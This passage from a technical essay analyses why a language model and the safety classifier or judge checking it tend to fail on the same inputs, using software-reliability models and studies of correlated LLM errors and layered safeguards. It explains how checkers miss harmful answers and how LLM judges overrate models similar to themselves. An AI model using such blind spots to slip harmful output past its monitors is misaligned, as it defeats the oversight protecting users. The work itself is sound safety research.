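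Using a completely different kind of checker does not guarantee a small covariance either. Ghanem argues that tools such as memory sanitisers, which stop a program when it misuses memory, do not share a language model's habits. But each tool covers only certain kinds of fault and misses the rest, so m(x) is close to 0 on the inputs it covers and close to 1 elsewhere. If the generator's remaining failures lie mostly outside the tool's coverage, the covariance is large, even though the generator and the tool have nothing in common.

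### A checker's miss rate depends on the generator

Popov and Strigini describe a checker's performance by its coverage, the probability that it flags a failure when one occurs. Coverage is one minus the miss rate on those failures, or 73 per cent in the example. They argue that coverage depends on both the checker and the program, because the checker judges the program's outputs, though engineers often quote it as a property of the checker alone. Even if users send the same requests to two generators, the checker will receive different answers from each.

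If the developer retrains the generator so that it never gives a harmful answer to an easy or moderate request, but does no better on hard ones, the generator's failure rate falls from 0.77 to 0.5 per cent. The checker's miss rate rises from 27 to 40 per cent, although the checker is unchanged, and the number of harmful answers released falls only from 2,099 to 2,000. If retraining instead reduces h on the hard requests from 0.5 to 0.05, the miss rate falls to 9 per cent and the stack releases 299 harmful answers.

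A better generator can even make the stack worse. Popov and Strigini describe a repair that removes failures the checker detected but introduces a fault it cannot detect. An update to a language model might remove 1,000 harmful answers per million requests, all of which the checker used to stop, and add 100 new ones that it misses. The generator would fail less often, but the stack would release 100 more harmful answers per million requests. An improvement is certain to help only if it corrects a component on some inputs without making it fail on any others. Retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee this, because it can change the answers to many requests at once.

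Popov and Strigini also warn against a common way of averaging test results, in which testers measure coverage in each class of inputs and weight it by how often that class occurs in use. In the example, this gives a coverage of 98.25 per cent. The right weights are the classes' shares of the generator's failures (12 per cent for easy requests, 23 per cent for moderate ones and 65 per cent for hard ones), which give a coverage of 73 per cent. Since the covariance can have either sign, the usual average is not a reliable upper or lower limit on the true coverage.

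A generator that rarely fails produces few failures to test its checker on. Engineers have the same problem with reliable programs and often solve it by fault injection, deliberately putting faults into a program and counting how many the checker detects. Popov and Strigini compare two cases to show when the results can be trusted.

Engineers can test a computer in which cosmic rays occasionally corrupt data by exposing it to stronger radiation with the same mix of particles. The same kinds of faults then occur more often, so the measured coverage should hold in normal use, provided the computer recovers from each fault before the next one strikes. Measured coverage is less reliable for a program with design faults, because the faults an experimenter inserts may be quite unlike those the programmers left behind. Coverage in use could in principle be anything from 0 to 1. Ranking several products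 by their results is no safer, because the best product could do worst on the inserted faults.

For a safety classifier, a collection of harmful text, which may be written by human testers or by a model without safety training, serves the same purpose as injected faults. The classifier's miss rate on the collection is a good estimate of its miss rate behind a given generator only if the collection resembles what that generator writes when it fails. Popov and Strigini accept that such tests are useful for finding and repairing weaknesses, but they ask researchers to compare the predictions with failures in real operation and to explain why a result should carry over from one setting to another. Their analysis holds the checker fixed and leaves out false alarms, which depend on the generator's harmless answers.

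### Failures linked at a fixed input

The formula for released harm assumes that the checker is equally likely to miss a harmful answer to x whether or not the generator wrote it. To see what happens without this assumption, let H be 1 if the generator's answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Let M be 1 if the checker passes a harmful answer to the same input and 0 if the checker stops it. When the generator's answer is harmless, imagine that a tester supplies a harmful one, so that M is always defined. The averages of H and M on input x are h(x) and m(x), and the system releases harm exactly when H and M are both 1, that is, when HM = 1.

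On a fixed input, the average of HM is h(x)m(x) + c(x), where c(x) is the covariance of H and M on that input. Averaging over inputs turns h(x)m(x) into E[h]E[m] + Cov(h, m), as before, so

harm released = E[h] E[m] + Cov(h, m) + E[c].

This follows from the law of total covariance, which splits the covariance of H and M into Cov(h, m), the covariance of their averages on each input, and E[c], the average of their covariances on each input. The product E[h]E[m] is the value that independent failures would give. Cov(h, m) is the effect of inputs that are difficult for both components. E[c], the term added earlier to the Eckhardt–Lee formula to account for shared causes, is the effect of anything that links their failures on the same input.

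Because H is either 0 or 1, the covariance at a fixed input can also be written as

c(x) = h(x) (1 − h(x)) × (miss probability when the generator has failed on x − miss probability when it has not).

The term is positive if a harmful answer from the generator is more likely to get past the checker than a tester's harmful answer to the same request. It is zero on inputs where the generator always fails or never fails. It may be negative if the developer trains the checker on the generator's own harmful answers, because the checker may then recognise those answers better than testers' answers.

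### How common tests link two programs

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, started from the Eckhardt–Lee model and worked out the extra term for one shared cause, the use of the same tests on both versions. Each team runs its program on a test suite, which is a set of inputs. They assume that the team notices every failure and repairs the faults responsible without adding new ones.

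Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a randomly chosen program still fails on x after testing with suite t. The suite is also random, because the same procedure could have generated many other suites. Averaging ξ(x, t) over the possible suites gives ζ(x), the probability that a random program fails on x after testing with a random suite. For tested programs, ζ(x) replaces θ(x) as the difficulty function, and it is never larger than θ(x).

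If each program has its own suite, drawn independently, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². Testing has then preserved independence at a fixed input. If both have the same suite t, they fail together with probability ξ(x, t)², and averaging over suites gives

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where T is the randomly chosen suite. Eckhardt and Lee found a variance over inputs, and this is a variance over suites. If one tested program fails on x, the suite probably lacked the tests that would have exposed the fault, so the other program is more likely to have kept its own faults there too.

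For example, suppose that a fifth of untested programs fail on some input x, and that half of the possible suites expose every fault responsible. After testing, ξ is 0 for those suites and 0.2 for the others, so ζ is 0.1. With separate suites, two programs fail together on x with probability 0.01. With a common suite, the probability is half of 0.2², or 0.02. In the extreme case, half of the suites leave every program correct on x and the other half leave every program wrong. The joint failure probability is then 0.5 with a common suite and 0.25 with separate suites.

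If programs A and B come from different methods, a common suite gives

P(both fail) = E[ζA] E[ζB] + Cov(ζA, ζB) + E[Cov(ξA, ξB)],

where the last covariance is over suites at a fixed input. These are the same three parts as in the formula for a generator and its checker. The last one can be negative in theory, if suites that test A thoroughly on an input tend to test B poorly there. Popov and Littlewood could not say what conditions would produce this, and doubted that it was realistic.

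They suggest that the same mathematics applies to other common influences. For instance, a correction sent to every team acts like a common test suite that covers only a few inputs, and a misleading correction acts like a suite that adds failures. *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) generalises the models to developments with several common influences.

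Sharing tests is sometimes better than keeping them separate. If tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, a project can run both suites on both programs. Each program then receives twice as many tests, and the pair fails together no more often than it would after separate testing. In the example above, the joint failure probability is 0.01 either way, but sharing lowers each program's own probability of failing on the input from 0.1 to 0.05. Separate suites are better when running tests takes most of the resources and the project can run only one suite on each program.

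Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, counts faults instead of failures on each input and reaches a milder conclusion about common tests. In his model, programmers draw their faults from a pool of typical mistakes, and β is the average proportion of one version's faults that the other also contains. If both teams remove faults in the same order, and that order is unrelated to how common each fault is, β stays about the same. If each team separately removes faults at random until a fraction f remains, β falls to fβ. Suppose 5 per cent of faults are shared and testing removes nine out of ten. After common testing, about 5 per cent of the remaining faults are still shared, compared with 0.5 per cent after separate random testing.

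The two models are compatible. Bishop compares the versions before and after testing, while Popov and Littlewood compare common testing with separate testing, and in both models separate testing leaves the versions more different. But Bishop's result depends on the order in which testing removes faults. If testing finds the rare faults first, the remaining faults are those that many programmers make, and β rises. In a preliminary look at the Knight–Leveson programs, he found little relation between how many versions contained a fault and how often it caused failures. This supports his assumption, but there were few shared faults.

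### Shared development of neural networks

Developers use examples to train a language model to refuse harmful requests and a classifier to recognise them. If both learn from the same collection of harmful examples, the collection acts like a common test suite, and neither component gets specific training on any kind of request missing from it.

Suppose the hard requests in the three-class example all concern one theme, and half of the collections a developer might assemble include it. If the collection includes the theme, the generator gives a harmful answer to a hard request with probability 0.1, and the checker misses it with probability 0.1. If not, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. The averages are h = 0.5 and m = 0.4, the same as before. If the generator and checker learned from separate collections, a harmful answer to a hard request would get past the checker with probability 0.5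 × 0.4 = 0.2. If they learned from the same collection, the probability would be the average of 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.7, which is 0.32.

The stack then releases an average of 3,299 harmful answers per million requests. Of these, 135 come from the product of the average rates, 1,964 from the covariance of difficulties and 1,200 from the shared collection. The shared collection raises the checker's miss rate on the generator's failures from 27 to 43 per cent.

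The analogy with testing is imperfect because Popov and Littlewood assume that repairing one fault never creates another, but training a network on a new example may change its behaviour on unrelated requests. Their argument for running all the tests on both programs therefore only partly supports training both the generator and its checker on every available example.

A developer may also save effort by adapting the classifier from the same pretrained network as the generator. If that network represents some language or subject poorly, both components inherit the weakness. Using another company's model for the checker removes only part of the overlap, because companies train on much of the same public text. Ghanem makes this point about code, citing an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62 per cent of the programs were vulnerable, and the errors were broadly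 the same across models.

He also argues that a model tends to write certain kinds of flaw because it treats them as normal, and so is unlikely to flag them. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which language models recognised their own text and rated it more favourably than human judges did. He says his wider claim, that models which write, defend and test software will fail together in all three roles, is a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

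Developers can also link the two components by using one to train the other. Popov and Littlewood analyse a similar practice called back-to-back testing, in which engineers run two versions on the same inputs and investigate only their disagreements. If versions that fail together always give the same wrong answer, this practice never improves the pair, because it corrects each version only on inputs where the other was already right.

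The counterpart for a language model is to train the generator on the checker's verdicts. In the three-class example, suppose this training removed every harmful answer the checker would have flagged and changed nothing else. The generator's harmful answers would fall from 7,700 to 2,099 per million requests, but the checker would miss all of them, so the stack would release as many harmful answers as before. Real training is less exact, and may also remove some harmful answers that the checker misses or teach the generator to write more of them.

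To measure such links, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the generator's own failures by its miss rate on failures from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, but the ratio depends on which requests the independent failures come from. In the original three-class example, if testers spread these failures over requests in proportion to ordinary use, difficulty alone produces a ratio of 15.6. If testers instead match them to the requests on which the generator fails, the ratio is 1.

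Matching requests does not reveal every shared cause, because once the generator and checker are trained, the dependence can appear in a different term of the formula. Suppose the developer trained both on a collection that lacks the theme of the hard requests. For this finished pair, h is 0.9 and m is 0.7 on those requests, and the checker may be just as likely to miss a tester's harmful answer as the generator's. The covariance at a fixed input is then zero, and the gap in the collection shows up in Cov(h, m), as if the requests were simply hard. To tell a shared training gap from requests that are simply hard, a developer would need to compare the failures of several generators and checkers with different training histories on the same requests.

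## What makes an input hard for a neural network

The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. One way to estimate it is to compare the failures of many networks on the same requests. Eckhardt and Lee did not have to define the population of versions, because their argument only required that it exist. Measuring θ for neural networks requires choosing specific networks, and different choices give different difficulty functions for the same inputs.

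### Which networks count as versions

The easiest way to produce a second version of a network is to train it again with a different random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. A developer can also change the architecture and keep the data, or fine-tune copies of one base model by continuing to train each copy on different examples. Researchers can collect finished models from different companies.

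Suppose company A's filters removed a regional slang term from its training text, and input x is a threat containing that term. A network fails on x if it does not recognise the threat.

| Population | What varies | θ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A's network, trained again with other seeds | Starting weights, order of examples | 0.9 |
| Other architectures trained on A's data | Design of the network | 0.8 |
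| Fine-tunes of A's network | Extra examples, some containing the term | 0.6 |
| Networks from companies A, B, C and D | Data, design and training | 0.3 |

In the last row, networks from B, C and D each fail on x with probability 0.1, and averaging these with A's 0.9 gives 0.3.

If company A trains two networks with different seeds and each fails on x with probability 0.9, both fail with probability 0.9² = 0.81. How much of this is attributed to difficulty depends on the population used to define θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen network fails on x. In the population of A's own networks, θ(x)² is also 0.81, so difficulty explains all the joint failures. In the population of four companies' networks, θ(x)² is 0.09, and the remaining 0.72 is attributed to a shared cause.

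More generally, let θᵣ(x) be the failure probability for networks built by recipe r, a particular combination of data, architecture and training. If θ(x) is the average of θᵣ(x) over recipes, two networks from the same randomly chosen recipe both fail on x with probability

E[θᵣ(x)²] = θ(x)² + Var(θᵣ(x)),

where the average and the variance are over recipes. This is Popov and Littlewood's formula for a common test suite, with a recipe in place of the suite. For the four companies it gives 0.21 = 0.09 + 0.12. With a separate population for each recipe, the whole 0.21 is difficulty. With one wide population, the variance counts as a shared cause.

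Even small changes in training can alter which inputs a network fails on. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) trained a network to classify sessions of internet traffic as clean or as attacks, then retrained it on twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 other sessions rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had got right before. Those figures imply about 3,900 mistakes before retraining and 1,700 afterwards, so nearly half of the later mistakes were new. The retraining changed the data as well as the weights, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the seed.

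When a language model samples its words, its repeated answers to a question form a still narrower population. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares this population with a wider one, fifteen small models making rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities. For a given question, the errors in repeated answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.010 and 0.032. But the correlation between two different models' average errors on each question was 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. The answers were thus close to independent once both the model and the question were fixed, but different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

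The right population of networks depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer deciding whether to buy a checker from another company needs to know how other companies' models fail. To separate an input's difficulty from the effects of shared training, the developer needs a population that includes networks without the pair's training. Few such networks exist because companies' data overlap so much. Ghanem lists six things that two models can share: training data, a base model, safety training and its vendor, surrounding tools, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. He suggests asking companies to disclose how much of their training data overlaps.

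Public collections of models contain many near-copies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. It listed 2,041 models, many of them individuals' adaptations of the same few base models. Kim and colleagues started from the 500 most accurate and took at most five from any individual, which left 349 after they removed those with unusable records. Without a limit per individual, a popular base model could dominate any estimate of θ.

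### Three kinds of hard input

Some inputs are worded ambiguously or have an incorrect reference label. For instance, reviewers may disagree about whether a chemistry question is harmful. Whichever label the test uses, it may count a sensible classifier as failing.

Other inputs are universally hard, meaning that they have a right answer but no learner can reliably find it from the input and the available data. For example, a question about drug doses might be harmless from a nurse and dangerous from a poisoner, and nothing in the conversation shows which one is asking.

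Networks fail on a third group of inputs because of a training gap, meaning that their training data lacked something other data would have supplied, such as the slang term above. Such a gap is a shared cause of failure, but if every network in a comparison has it, the results look the same as for a universally hard input.

These cases need different remedies. A tester can correct a wrong label, and a developer can train the checker on data it was missing. Neither remedy helps with a universally hard input, so the developer has to obtain more information, ask a person or accept some errors.

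When every model gets a question wrong, the particular wrong answers they give can help to show why. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 language models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and all 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23 per cent would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 per cent. Scattered answers suggest guessing, as expected on universally hard questions, while unanimous answers suggest either that the models had learned the same mistake or that the answer key was wrong, and only checking the key can show which.

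Wrong labels can also make better models falsely appear to fail more alike. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. Suppose also that two models make mistakes independently, and that each chooses at random among the wrong options when it is mistaken. If each model knows the answer to 60 per cent of the questions, the two give the same answer on 37 per cent of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each knows 90 per cent, they agree on 78 per cent. The better models make few real mistakes, so most of their shared failures are on questions that both answered correctly but the key had wrong.

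In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly mislabelled. Removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3 per cent, so wrong labels were not the main reason those models erred together.

### Estimating difficulty

The simplest estimate of θ(x) is k/M, where k is the number of models that fail on x out of M tested. It assumes that the models are random draws from the right population. One model's failures are not enough to estimate θ(x), because they depend on both the difficulty of the input and that model's own weaknesses, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out.

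Chance makes difficulty seem more uneven than it is. Suppose that each of ten models fails with probability 0.1 on every input. θ does not vary at all, but k/M will be zero on some inputs and 0.3 on others. The average of (k/M)² is 0.019, almost twice the true value of θ², which is 0.01. A researcher can correct this by using the proportion of pairs of models in which both fail,

k(k − 1) / (M(M − 1)),

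which has an average of exactly θ² if the models fail independently at a fixed input.

The estimate is also circular if it includes the two models whose joint failures it is meant to explain. On an input where only those two of the ten fail, the estimate is 0.2, so the input looks fairly hard even though the cause may be something that only those two share. A researcher can avoid this by using models outside the pair, known below as probe models:

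1. Work out the proportion of probe models that fail on each input.
2. Group the inputs for which this proportion is similar.
3. Within each group, multiply the two failure rates of the pair. This is how often both would fail if only difficulty connected them.
4. Average the results, weighting each group by its frequency in use, and compare the total with the observed joint failure rate.

This method assumes that θ is nearly constant within each group and that the probe models do not share the pair's particular causes of failure. It needs many probe models. With only ten, about 18 per cent of inputs whose true θ is 0.02 will cause at least one failure by chance and be grouped with harder inputs. Each group then contains inputs of varying difficulty, and the effect of that variation looks like a shared cause.

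The choice of probe models matters even more than their number. In an invented example, probe models A and B learned from the same data, which lacks one theme, and they fail independently on any given input.

| Class of input | Frequency | Failure probability of A, and of B | Probe models with the same data | Probe models with other data | Joint failures of A and B per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
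| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 360 |
| Universally hard | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8,000 |
| Missing theme | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 8,000 |
| All inputs | 1 | 0.058 | | | 16,360 |

The missing theme is as hard as the universally hard inputs for probe models trained on the same data, so the researcher puts both classes in one group. Probe models trained on other data handle the theme easily, so the researcher groups it with the ordinary inputs. In this second group, A and B each fail on 4 per cent of inputs, and would fail together on 0.16 per cent if difficulty were the only link between their failures.

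| Joint failures per million inputs | Same data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if A and B were independent | 3,364 | 3,364 |
| Added by difficulty | 12,996 | 6,156 |
| Left over for shared causes | 0 | 6,840 |
| Observed | 16,360 | 16,360 |

Difficulty seems to explain all of the dependence between A and B with the first set of probe models, but it explains less than half with the second. If all the probe models had the same gap, the researcher would make the same mistake with a thousand of them as with ten.

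A random-intercept model estimates difficulty and ability together. It comes from item response theory, which test designers use to compare exam questions. It assumes that

log-odds that model i fails on x = a(x) − b(i),

where a(x) is the difficulty of the input and b(i) the ability of the model. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of failing divided by the probability of succeeding. If a(x) = 0, a model with b = 0 fails half the time and one with b = 1 fails 27 per cent of the time. If a(x) = −3, they fail 4.7 and 1.8 per cent of the time.

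The researcher assumes that the values of a(x) follow a bell curve and estimates its width from all the models' results. Averaging the product of two models' failure probabilities over the curve gives the joint failure rate that difficulty alone would produce. The researcher attributes any joint failures beyond that rate to a shared cause. The bell curve also keeps the estimate of a(x) from becoming extreme when few models have tried x. But the formula has only one scale of difficulty, which implies that all models rank the inputs in the same order. If one family of models fails more often on slang and another on arithmetic, the difference will appear as dependence within each family.

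*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) used a closely related model, which gives each question its own difficulty without assuming that difficulties follow a bell curve. One of its data sets came from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, and covered 72 language models on questions in 57 subjects. When the analysis allowed only for differences in ability, the models seemed to fail together more often than expected. This excess shrank substantially or changed sign once the analysis also allowed questions to differ in difficulty.

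That is good evidence that much of the apparent dependence between models comes from failures common to the whole population. However, the fitted difficulty includes the effects of wrong labels and any training gap that all 72 models share. Small negative correlations are also expected, because fitting a separate difficulty to each question by maximum likelihood forces the models' deviations on that question to add up to zero. With 72 models, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.014.

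Researchers can estimate an input's difficulty independently of any network's training by asking several people to answer or label it and measuring the proportion who are wrong or who disagree. Disagreement is particularly useful for finding flawed inputs. The method assumes that people and networks find the same inputs hard, which seems to be only partly true. *RIDE* (2025) compared the failure rates of 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions with difficulty ratings from a competition-mathematics community, and found a question-level rank correlation of only 0.34. These are ratings, not measured human error rates, so part of the mismatch may come from the raters.

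Probe models and human judgements tend to err in opposite directions as measures of difficulty. When probe models have the same training gaps as the language model and its classifier, failures caused by those gaps look like difficulty. Human judgements miss inputs that people find easy but all networks find hard, so ordinary difficulty for networks can look like a shared cause. Using both gives a rough range, but neither figure is a strict limit.

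### Early studies of neural networks

In the late 1990s, researchers were building redundant systems from neural networks that recognised written characters. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, this work found that the value of diversity depended on whether the networks failed together and on whether they then gave the same wrong answer. It also found that carefully planning each network's training could make the networks more diverse, but it offered little practical advice on how to do this.

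Later work on image classifiers compared the mistakes of networks with those of people. Geirhos and colleagues introduced a measure called error consistency in 2020. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe it as the proportion of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

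κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two independent classifiers that are each right on 90 per cent of images will both be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.5. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found early signs that classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

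The chance correction in κ does not control for difficulty, because it assumes a classifier is equally likely to fail on every image. Suppose two classifiers fail independently on any given image, each is right on 95 per cent of easy images and 55 per cent of hard ones, and half the images are hard. Chance agreement is 62.5 per cent and actual agreement is 70.5 per cent, so κ is 0.21 only because the same images are hard for both classifiers.

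### Wrong answers across hundreds of language models

Kim and colleagues asked how often two language models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They used existing results from the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, and from HELM, where all had four.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.423 | 0.60 |
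| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Pairs that agree more than random | 100% | 97.5% |
| Extra agreement, same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Extra agreement, same architecture | 0.076 | not available |

The last two rows come from a regression that also accounts for the models' accuracy. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on more of their wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

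Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are much more plausible than others, so two models with no common training could both choose the same one. Kim and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and they acknowledge that some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are closer to being right. Errors in the answer key, as in the earlier example, could also explain part of the greater agreement among accurate models.

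Kim and colleagues' measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, because it counts only questions that both got wrong. It is still relevant to checkers, because the experiment used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, so this judge passed a wrong answer only if it had given the same one. Its miss rate on another model's failures is therefore the share of those failures on which it is also wrong, multiplied by how often the two models agree when both are wrong. If a judge were wrong on half of a generator's failures and agreed with the generator on 60 per cent of those, it would pass 30 per cent of the wrong answers. In the experiment, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

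In a separate test, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and subtracted their own rating from each model's. The resulting errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. Any mistakes in the human ratings would make the models' errors look more correlated than they are, because subtracting the same mistaken rating from two models' scores adds the same error to both.

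Comparing pairs of models avoids some of these problems. Difficulty common to all models raises the agreement of every pair, so it cannot by itself explain why models from the same company agree more than others of similar accuracy. Shared development is a more likely explanation. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, however, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures still agreed on about 40 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, three times the rate expected by chance. Sharing both a company and an architecture added only about 14 percentage points. Most of the excess agreement therefore came from something that models from different companies share, which could be difficulty, tempting wrong answers or common training data.

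The study of numerical estimates also found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. If the fifteen models' biases had been unrelated, averaging their estimates should have reduced the bias by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15. In the main results, averaging did not reduce it at all.

Majority voting can fail for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. This result is possible in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because voting lowers accuracy on inputs that most versions get wrong. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, though some of those answers may have been lucky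 guesses. The comparison did not control for difficulty.

### Similarity and judging

Goel and colleagues adapted error consistency to language models. Their measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option. They applied it to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, on MMLU-Pro and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both sets of questions.

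CAPA's chance correction, like the original one, assumes that a model is equally likely to fail on every question, so uneven difficulty raises the score. Goel and colleagues examined difficulty separately and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder of the trend in similarity with accuracy. This makes it less likely that better models look alike merely because their remaining mistakes are on harder questions, but it does not show how much of the similarity at a given accuracy comes from difficulty.

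The trend was also stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem enough to make mistakes more diverse.

In another experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 per cent of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41 per cent right and the Llama model 51 per cent. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

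This is closer to a generator and its checker than agreement on multiple-choice questions is, because the judge assesses another model's answer. It does not establish that similarity caused the higher scores. Goel and colleagues note that testing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If the judge and the generator both find certain questions hard, the judge may accept wrong answers to them because it cannot tell they are wrong, whatever the two models' training had in common.

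### Predicting correlated failure from compressed text

In the September 2026 preprint *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together without looking at the questions they failed on. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models, including recent systems such as GPT-5.6, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They measured how different two models' answers were by compressing them.

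A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its regularities. If two texts have regularities in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. With C(x) as the compressed length of x, and xy as the two texts joined, the distance is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

The compression distance between two texts is close to 0 if one adds almost nothing to the other and close to 1 if they have almost nothing in common. But two texts may also compress well together because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of each answer, which kept their frequencies but destroyed their order, and measured the distance again. They then used regression to remove the part of the original distance that the distance between the shuffled texts could predict.

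They compared what remained with the models' failures on ten separate benchmarks, where each model answered every question five times. For each pair, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a proportion of the cases in which at least one was wrong. They also worked out the proportion to expect by chance. If the models' overall failure rates are pᵢ and pⱼ, this is

pᵢpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) × h,

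where h is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match, estimated from the other 36 models and averaged over questions.

The factor h allows for tempting wrong answers. The rest of the formula uses only overall failure rates and ignores which questions are hard, so Tieman and Markou controlled for difficulty only in part. Suppose two models each fail on 80 per cent of a hard quarter of the questions and never on the others, their failures are independent on any given question, and h is 0.5. They will give the same wrong answer in 33 per cent of the cases where at least one is wrong, compared with an expected 5.6 per cent. The corrected score would be 0.29 even with no shared cause.

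Pairs of models whose answers were further apart after the correction for byte frequencies tended to share fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. It was strongest, at −0.452, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The average score for correlated failure was 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 in the fifth with the least similar.

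As in the regression by Kim and colleagues, difficulty common to every model is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it would raise the scores of similar and dissimilar pairs alike. The result suggests that something specific to pairs of models makes them fail together. But a rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in ranks remaining after the controls. The result also depends on the correction for byte frequencies. Without it, pairs with more distant texts shared slightly more wrong answers (a correlation of 0.101). Tieman and Markou argue that the correction isolates the more meaningful part of the distance, but they have not yet tested whether choosing models with distant texts makes a combined system more reliable.

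Their score also combines failing on the same question with choosing the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether models with similar text share more blind spots or merely tend to choose the same wrong options.

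## Evidence from layered safeguards around language models

Most studies of correlated errors described so far compare models that answer the same questions. Two preprints instead measured how often the safeguards in a stack fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked two open language models behind seven safeguards. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of rules and four language models on the same list of dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, and counted the actions each failed to stop.

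### Correlation and equivalent layers

Both preprints report the correlation φ, which Ron and colleagues also calculated for programs written by coding agents. If two safeguards have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and both miss the same input with probability p₁₂, then

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The numerator is the excess over the joint rate that independence would give. The denominator scales it so that φ is 0 for independent safeguards and 1 for safeguards that miss exactly the same inputs. Solving for the joint rate gives

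p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both safeguards have the same miss rate p, each also misses a proportion p + φ(1 − p) of the inputs the other misses. For accurate safeguards p is small, so this proportion is close to φ. Two safeguards that each miss 1 per cent of inputs would both miss 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent. With φ = 0.3, they would both miss about 31 in 10,000.

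In the Eckhardt–Lee model, two versions drawn from one population have the same failure rate, E[θ], and their joint rate exceeds the product by Var(θ). Therefore

φ = Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ])).

In the earlier example with easy, moderate and hard inputs, φ is 0.32, although only difficulty links the versions.

Unequal miss rates limit φ, because two safeguards cannot both miss more inputs than the better one misses alone. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible φ is

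√(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

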